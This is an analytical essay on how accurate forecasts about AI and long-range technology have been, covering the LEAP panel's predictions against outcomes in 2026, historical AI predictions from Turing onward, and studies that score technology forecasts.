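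The researchers surveyed answered two nearly identical questions, but their answers were 69 years apart. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job.

The previous survey, in 2022, gave dates of 2060 and 2164 for the two questions. Changing the question therefore shifted the date more than a year of news did, including the release of ChatGPT. Researchers also tend to give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it will reach a certain probability.

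Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each survey respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment. For example, if three researchers give a milestone a 10%, 30% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050, analysts could report the median, 30%, or the mean, 43%.

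LEAP has reduced these problems by stating exactly how it will resolve most of its questions. The Richter question is an exception. "Comparable to electricity" could mean electricity in 1900, when few homes had it, or in 1950, so two members who expect the same future might choose different levels.

### The forecasts against events

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems of the kind a doctoral student might spend several days on, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains hard programming problems. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take skilled people.

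| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Well below 23% by the end of 2026 (average in each group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR task length | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
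| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were very far off on the first two tests. Only 23% of experts had expected AI to score 90% or more on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and it reached that score more than four years before then. The METR forecast was closer, but the experts made it in April and May 2026, when the longest tasks took 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour result while the survey was still open, so nearly all the progress the experts expected by December had already happened.

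The forecast for use at work missed by less than it appears to. LEAP had shown its members a starting value of 2% for late 2024, so their forecast of 4% meant that use would double in about a year. The economists who produced the starting value later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, and on the new figures use grew by about 40%. The panel therefore underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth.

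Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and only a few of LEAP's questions have resolved so far. Mathematics and coding scores also tend to rise together, so three misses on them are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Still, the misses were all underestimates of progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than the AI experts did.

### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one when LEAP began. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were more cautious, and their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

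On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof by an internal AI system about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

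The claim is probably right but not yet official. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone and said the problem "may finally have been resolved". According to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years, so it can't award a prize before late 2028. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim one.

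OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force stirring the fluid. The official problem statement allows this, although many mathematicians would also like to know what happens without one. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

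Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports a dispute over credit for the result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted work on related equations hours earlier, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on it, which OpenAI denies. The dispute doesn't affect LEAP's question, because AI helped substantially whichever side is right.

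One complete solution that holds up is enough to settle LEAP's question, so other claims could also settle it. In November, Alpöge published the Riemann proof, and he and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can break down without any outside force, though they haven't yet released some data that others need to check this claim. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists also accepted an OpenAI proof of the first half of a third Millennium problem, though they said they didn't fully understand the written version.

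If the event happens by 2040, an expert who gave it a 60% chance will get a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable, and one who gave it 30% will get 0.49. The score doesn't reflect how surprising the timing was. If a 60% chance is spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, each year gets only 4 percentage points, and most experts presumably thought later years were more likely than the first. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

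### Faster progress and social impact

Experts who underestimated AI's test scores by four years may not have underestimated its effect on society. If the test results persuaded the economists to double their probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 28%, but they kept their growth forecasts for each scenario, their overall growth forecast would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.7%. To go much higher, they would have to change their minds about what capable AI does to an economy, and a FrontierMath score is very weak evidence of that.

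The panel's forecasts were also least accurate for tests that a computer can mark, and AI companies can train systems to pass such tests far more easily than to reorganise a hospital.

LEAP's members seem to share this view. They expected AI to make a large difference to health by 2050, but many doubted that new treatments would be the main reason deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria fell, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths a year from the three diseases if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. But the panel expected life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only from 5.4 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progressed.

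The experts also guessed how much an American chatbot user would need to be paid to give up AI for a month in 2026. Their median was about $450, or $5,400 a year. In 2019 experiments, people wanted about $8,400 to give up email for a year and $17,500 to give up search engines. The comparison is rough because the methods differed and a few heavy users pull the average up, but it doesn't suggest that the panel thought chatbots were already more valuable than those older technologies. The experts expected AI to match the value of search engines by 2030 if progress is rapid.

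Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is a weak test of their long-run views, because most people who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2030s would have made the same forecast for 2026. Companies and consumers did spend more on AI than superforecasters expected, so the panel's caution extended beyond test scores. Revenue is better evidence of impact than a test score because it shows that customers expect the product to be worth the price, but it doesn't measure gains in output.

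### Who answers, and what agreement is worth

People who agree to answer questions about AI every month may be unusually impressed by it. Only about 7% of the 4,013 experts on LEAP's expanded lists completed a survey, and only 3.5% of those at AI companies did. Murphy and colleagues adjust the results so that the panel resembles their original lists in recorded characteristics, which makes little difference to the main findings. But they can't adjust for enthusiasm, because nobody recorded it for those who didn't reply.

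The superforecasters are a useful check because LEAP chose them for their accuracy on geopolitical questions, not for interest in AI. About 60 of the 67 it invited are on the panel, so few can have opted out. Their 65.5% for level 8 or above is close to the experts' 70%. Economists and employees of AI companies also gave similar answers, which suggests that professional interest isn't driving the result. However, the groups are small, so these comparisons could miss a fair-sized difference between them.

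Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP pays its members partly for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. Under the Brier score, for example, where lower is better, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. But this works only if someone eventually settles the question. No one will settle the Richter question, so members lose nothing by exaggerating their answers to it, even though those answers are the panel's most relevant. On the three scenarios for 2030, the rule rewards members for predicting each other's votes, even if they think the majority will be wrong.

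Individuals disagree a lot, even where groups agree. Across LEAP's first three surveys, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. For instance, a quarter of the experts expected more than half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

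Averaging many forecasts usually improves accuracy because independent errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share. LEAP's members read the same papers, use the same chatbots and reason from the same few cases, such as electricity. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the average of 339 experts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. If a tenth is shared, it is about as accurate as the average of ten. Nobody knows the true share, but all the groups missed on mathematics and coding, which suggests that it isn't small.

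Much of the panel's evidence is therefore available to anyone from economic history and current adoption figures, so a forecaster who has already used those shouldn't count the 70% as separate confirmation. The figure does show that people who know the field, and skilled forecasters with no stake in it, don't regard the importance forecast as hype. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether the members who do best on short-term questions also differ from the rest in their views about 2040. The first results will come mostly from tests of AI's abilities, and the members who predict those best may be no better than the others at predicting how societies will use AI.

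## Forecasts about learning machines since the 1950s and how they turned out

Nobody can score the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2040 yet, but many of the forecasts people have made about learning machines since 1950 have passed their deadlines. Optimists usually set dates that were too early for particular jobs and products, while sceptics often assumed that the limits of the methods they knew were permanent. Both patterns come mainly from famous forecasts, though, some of which are famous only because they were so wrong.

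### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) forecast that in about fifty years, computers that could store about a billion binary digits would play this game so well that, after five minutes, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying which was the computer.

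Turing also gave a practical reason for making the machine learn. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need about fifty years to write a billion digits, even if they discarded nothing. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program, like a child's mind, and teach it. He had tried this, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected that a machine's teacher would often not know what was going on inside it, which is true of the people who train neural networks today.

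No program met Turing's standard at the yearly Loebner Prize contests around 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which interrogators tried to tell a person from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a character. The interrogators were right 27% of the time, so Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. But his standard isn't very demanding, since ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled interrogators 23% of the time in the same study.

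Turing seems to have greatly underestimated how much storage the task would take. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up 2,800 times the storage he allowed.

Turing also tried to explain why so many people were sure that a machine would never learn from experience or do anything really new. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which each did one job and had very little storage. Storage for even a thousand digits had been rare until shortly before he wrote. The same explanation fits several later sceptics.

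### The perceptron

In July 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy had the beginnings of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The computer was the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*, the Mark I version was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

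Rosenblatt (1958) encouraged these expectations by announcing in his laboratory's magazine that a machine would soon be able to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim that factories could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. The *Times* also said that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. Machines can now do both, though this took more than fifty years. Nobody has good evidence that any of them is conscious.

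A perceptron works much like the formulas that Meehl compared with clinicians. It adds up points for the inputs that are on and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a cut-off. A learning rule adjusts the points slightly after each wrong output.

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that for some tasks, no choice of points works. A simple example is controlling a staircase light that has one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let the switches be worth *a* and *b* points, and the cut-off be *c*.

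- With neither switch up, the total is 0 and the light should be off, so *c* must be above 0.
- With one switch up, the light should be on, so *a* and *b* must each be at least *c*.
- With both up, the light should be off, so *a* + *b* must be below *c*.

These conditions contradict each other, because two numbers that are each at least *c* add up to at least 2*c*.

A second layer solves the problem by adding a unit that comes on only when both switches are up and is worth −2 points. If each switch is worth 1 point and the cut-off is 1, the total is 0 with neither switch up, 1 with one up and 0 with both up, so the light comes on only when exactly one switch is up.

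Minsky and Papert considered networks with more layers and gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is a bit harsh, because in the full passage, which Quotewise reproduces, Minsky and Papert describe confirming or rejecting the judgment as an important research problem. Researchers lacked a good way to set the numbers, or weights, for the units in the middle layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised one in 1986. Their method, backpropagation, works out how much each number contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Most neural networks still learn this way.

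Papert (1988) wrote that readers had taken the book *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had no future, when it had shown a much weaker result about networks with one layer. He also admitted that the book had been misleading.

### Two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI collapses. The first came in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report for the British government and after American defence officials lost patience with slow progress. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and the special computers that ran them.

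EPFL, a Swiss university, summarises a common claim that the pessimism of Minsky and Papert's book pushed researchers into symbolic AI and so contributed to the second AI winter. The book probably sped up the move away from neural networks, but symbolic AI already had more money and prestige, and its supporters had good reason to treat the book as conclusive.

The two AI winters are weak evidence about the limits of learning from data. Neural networks had lost most of their funding before the first, and the second mainly affected expert systems, which were expensive partly because people had to write and maintain every rule. But funding is a poor guide to a method's prospects, since neural networks had little of it in 1975 and are now the method behind chatbots.

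### Big data

In 1969, the year *Perceptrons* was published, the linguist Noam Chomsky called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion under any known interpretation. Language models now work by calculating such probabilities one word at a time.

Three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, made the opposite case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), arguing that a simple model with a lot of data beats an elaborate one with less. According to O'Reilly's *Managing a Workforce of Djinns*, Google had assembled a trillion words from the web, full of spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences but about a million times as many as in the carefully edited collections linguists had used.

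They were right about the importance of data but wrong about simplicity, because an elaborate model did better once it had enough data. In 2016 Google replaced its translation system, which relied on counts of matching phrases, with a much more elaborate neural network, and reported about 60% fewer errors on average in the languages it tested.

Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that with enough data, scientists could rely on correlation and stop building models of causes. Google Flu Trends, launched the same year, soon showed the danger of relying on correlation alone. AlphaFold is the strongest evidence for Anderson's view, but its designers built in a lot of knowledge about evolution and geometry.

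The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, forecast in *Big data* (2011) that by 2018 the United States could be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills. In August 2018 LinkedIn estimated a shortage of about 152,000 people with data science skills. McKinsey and LinkedIn defined the skills differently, so the match is partly luck, but the forecast was at least roughly right.

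McKinsey was less successful at forecasting financial value. It thought big data could be worth $300 billion a year to American health care. In 2016, it estimated that health care had captured only 10% to 20% of the potential value, compared with 50% to 60% for location-based services. Hospitals had the data but had been much slower to change how they worked.

Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, predicted a "big-data winter" in a 2014 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. He said that companies were promising too much, and that within two to five years people would say big data had come and gone. He was worried about chance correlations, like those among Google's flu searches. These arise easily because even a database with only 30 yes-or-no columns has more than a billion possible combinations of answers.

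Jordan's warning about false patterns was sound, but the winter he predicted did not come. Goldfarb and colleagues' figures imply that American job postings listing machine learning as a skill rose about twentyfold between 2010 and 2019. His forecast was more accurate about the term "big data", which people did stop using.

### Radiologists, drivers and software

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

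Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists, and demand has grown since. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke.

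Hinton was closer to right about AI's ability to read medical images. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI systems for radiology. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists still made the decisions, screening with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than ordinary screening and cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

But reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and much of the rest talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. She adds that many systems do worse in a new hospital than in tests, that insurers and regulators have been cautious, and that doctors order more scans when results come back faster. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

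Following his advice would have cost the United States about 5,500 radiologists by 2026, or roughly one in seven. Radiologists there train for about five years after medical school, so if programmes had taken nobody from 2017, the country would have lost five classes of about 1,100 graduates each.

Hinton's mistake was common at the time. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021 human drivers still provided nearly all of them, and Lyft sold its self-driving division.

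Software companies had an interest in similar claims. Chris Chelliah, an executive at Oracle, forecast in a piece titled *2018* (Chelliah, 2017) that machine learning would change life and work more than any technology since the internet. Oracle sells the cloud services he recommended. He cited a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI would be in "almost every new software product" by 2020. Nobody seems to have counted, but the forecast was almost certainly false unless AI includes features as simple as search autocomplete. Chelliah also warned that businesses that waited would be left behind. Nearly six years later, fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

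### The forecasts side by side

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers will do well in a five-minute conversation test | About 2000 | True by 2025 |
| US Navy and Rosenblatt, 1958 | Perceptrons will recognise people, translate speech and be conscious | None | True of later machines, except for consciousness |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Extra layers will probably be "sterile" | None | False |
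| Chomsky, 1969 | The probability of a sentence is a useless notion | None | False |
| Anderson, 2008 | Correlation will replace theory | None | False so far |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | Simple models with more data will win | None | Right about data, wrong about simplicity |
| McKinsey, 2011 | A shortage of 140,000–190,000 analysts | 2018 | About right |
| Jordan, 2014 | A big-data winter | 2016–2019 | False |
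| Zimmer, 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | False |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | True of some tasks but not of the job |
| Gartner, quoted by Chelliah, 2017 | AI in almost every new software product | 2020 | Almost certainly false |

Hinton, Zimmer and Gartner all expected a method that worked in demonstrations to take over a whole job or product within five years. Such delays matter little to a forecast that covers a century.

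But we can call a forecast early only after it comes true, as Turing's did. Hinton's forecast about radiologists may prove to be early or simply wrong. Calling every failed forecast early assumes that all of them will eventually come true.

Minsky, Papert and Chomsky made something close to Turing's "scientific induction" mistake. They gave good reasons why the methods of 1969 couldn't do certain things, but those reasons didn't apply to methods that nobody had invented yet. Jordan's error was different. He wrongly expected disappointed customers to stop paying, but he never said that the methods had reached their limit.

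The table is unfair to sceptics in one respect. A claim that machines will never do something can be proved false but never proved true, so a list of settled claims of this kind can contain only failures. Sceptics can be proved right only when the forecast they doubt has a deadline, and few people remember those who correctly doubted Zimmer, Gartner or Hinton's five-year forecast.

### A larger sample of predictions

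Even an accurate table of famous forecasts can mislead, because it shows that forecasting errors happen but not how often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 forecasts are wrong, and people are ten times as likely to remember a wrong forecast as a right one. About 71% of the forecasts they remember will then be wrong, compared with 20% of all the forecasts made.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger sample. Two researchers searched the literature for the paper and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines with human-level abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if a prediction gave a range and the median if it reported several experts' views.

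The predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined were often fifty years apart. About a third of them (21 of 62 labelled as experts' and 13 of 33 labelled as non-experts') put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They had expected this, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters can't get that feedback about human-level AI while it doesn't exist.

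According to a popular joke, AI researchers predict that human-level machines will arrive just in time to save them from death. One study found little support for this. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, and the 62 "experts" were predictions that rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by the predictors' actual work.

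| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although the last row probably describes only eight people. People trying to build general intelligence were far more optimistic than other AI researchers. That could mean they knew more, or that optimists are more likely to choose that work.

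AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections. The project removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions about other things, and added some missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. The median date stayed at 2030, but the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. In surveys, similar people gave dates about a decade later than those in these public statements, as we would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

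The same bias may explain why early researchers seem so overconfident. All six pre-1980 predictions in the corrected data were more optimistic than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger early survey, which the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, was not especially optimistic. Most of the computer scientists surveyed expected human-level machines to take more than 40 years. The field's reputation for overoptimistic predictions seems to come from a few people who made them in public.

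In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guesses that the preference for publishing exciting dates makes public predictions too early, by less than ten years, and that optimists' choice of AI as a career adds about twenty years to the error in the most enthusiastic groups. These guesses are rough, but they suggest discounting a researcher's public statement more heavily than a survey answer.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) added five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which predicted that ten scientists would make a significant advance in one summer. They advised trusting models over experts' unaided judgment and being less certain about all predictions. This advice doesn't depend on the spreadsheet error, but five famous cases have the same selection problem as the table of forecasts.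 All this work is also about when machines will match humans, but machine learning could become very important without matching them.

### Scoring a complete list

A forecaster can avoid the selection problem by writing down every forecast in advance and scoring all of them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, did this for 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reports a Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always answering 50%. Of the 11 forecasts he could score, seven came true. The four misses were all forecasts of achievements that AI had not managed by the end of the year, such as solving speech recognition and playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* better than people.

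Brundage did best where he could extend a trend on a graph, and worst where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a feeling that a subject was "hot". For example, he gave an 80% chance that the best system's median score across a set of Atari games would be 300% to 500% of a professional tester's. The best result was 434%, but that system used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best score he found with comparable resources was 223%. He points out that the forecast, though right as worded, could give a misleading impression of how much the methods had improved.

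At least one of the missed forecasts was early by only about a year. In October 2018, OpenAI announced a system that beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge*. On a list with one-year deadlines, a delay that short makes an otherwise good forecast count as a miss. It would make almost no difference to a forecast for 2100, but nobody has a complete list of century-long forecasts to score.

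## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Researchers have checked several large collections of old technology forecasts item by item. Across these studies, the share of long-range forecasts (ten or more years ahead) that came true ranges from 14% to about 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a success, so none of these figures can be used directly as the odds that the forecast of machine learning's importance will come true.

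### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A rating of 3 meant that the innovation hadn't happened yet but might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

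About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

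Albright attributes this to decades of falling computing costs. Lower costs let more people experiment, which led to further innovations and lowered costs again. Machine learning runs on the same chips, so the 80% is encouraging for people who forecast its importance. But forecasts about learning machines in particular have tended to come true late, which is a reason to discount that figure. Albright's panel also judged only whether an innovation had arrived, not how much it mattered.

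Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on their main list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true. They called a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances from 17% to 83%. They must therefore have put the 100 forecasts on their main list above 83%.

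If Kahn and Wiener gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They did say they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but 45% is a poor result for a list headed "very likely".

### Failures that came true later

In *Megamistakes* (1989), the marketing professor Steven Schnaars reviewed past forecasts of growing markets and concluded that most, especially those for new technology, had been far too optimistic, though he too found computing to be an exception. He thought forecasters became infatuated with a technology, assumed its price would keep falling, and forgot to ask whether customers wanted it.

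Even successful technologies were slow to spread. Video recorders and microwave ovens both went on sale soon after the Second World War, but took more than twenty years to find a mass market. Microwave ovens seemed about to become popular in the late 1960s, until people heard that they leaked radiation. News reports did not mention that the ovens had leaked when testers dropped them from a great height.

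Schnaars advised businesses to assume that the future would be similar to the present, but some of the technologies he listed as failures later succeeded in other forms. These included picture phones, telephones combined with computers, and Videotex, an early service that sent pages of information to a screen. By 2014, smartphones, webcams and the web did everything these products were meant to do. A 1970 forecast that video calls would be common in the twenty-first century would have been right, even though a company that built a picture-phone factory that year would have lost its money.

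According to Schnaars, computing was the only industry in which dazzling forecasts had regularly come true. He thought this was because computers steadily got cheaper and better, so their market kept growing, whereas most other industries changed more erratically.

In 1989 this looked like a minor exception, but many of the other products have since become part of computing. The picture phone failed when a telephone company had to sell it as a separate device, but succeeded as a cheap addition to computers people already owned. Machine learning reaches most of its users in the same way, so picture phones and microwave ovens may be poor guides to how quickly it will spread.

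### One forecast under two rules

Fye and colleagues (2013) scored technology forecasts that gave a year for some event. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports their results: about 38% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

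Kott and Perconti's own study found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sets of publications that began to appear in the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields. They could give partial credit, and counted a forecast as entirely true if a system it described had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the developed world. Kott and Perconti call the overall accuracy "quite high", and Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives 76% for what appears to be this study.

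Suppose that in 1995 an analyst forecast a robot scout vehicle for 2020, and the first one appeared in 2008. Fye and colleagues' rule would allow this 25-year forecast a margin of 7.5 years on either side, from mid-2012 to mid-2027. The vehicle appeared before then, so the forecast would count as a miss. Under Kott and Perconti's rule it would count as a hit, because the vehicle existed by 2020.

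Under their rule, a forecast of self-driving cars by 2021 would also have counted as correct, since a driverless taxi service was already running in part of Arizona. But John Zimmer's forecast that such cars would provide most of Lyft's rides by then would have failed. The importance forecast is much more like Zimmer's, because it concerns how much people will use a technology and what effect it will have, so the 76% probably overstates its chance of being right.

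| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, various fields | 11 or more | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Albright | 100 technical innovations | 33 | An average rating of 2 or better | about 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care | 30 | Right about whether it would happen | 72% |
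| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | about 20 to 30 | The system existed somewhere | about 76% |

The mental health study, which Kott and Perconti describe, is the only one in the table with an obvious baseline. In 1981, forecasters said nine developments would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least that well about 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of skill, but only in one small subject.

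*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to a broader sample of 769 forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents such as *The Year 2000* and United Nations reports. Their subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which suggests that the optimism Schnaars found may be particular to new technology.

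Mullins's team considered 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, but could establish what had happened for only 435 of them and based their statistics on 423. If outcomes that are easy to look up, such as population, are also easier to predict, the sample overstates how accurate long-range forecasts are. Economic forecasts did poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about the forecast of machine learning's importance if it is read as a claim about growth.

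### Why hit rates teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned that study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. He was disappointed, concluding in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that past forecasting exercises offer little useful evidence on the question.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 can be checked. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was slightly too high.

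Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual number, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it impossible to check their calibration. Most studies have no baseline either, so a high hit rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Anyone can build a good record by forecasting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Mullins did compare the forecasts she studied with uninformed guesses and found them more accurate, but Muehlhauser doesn't find her model of guessing convincing.

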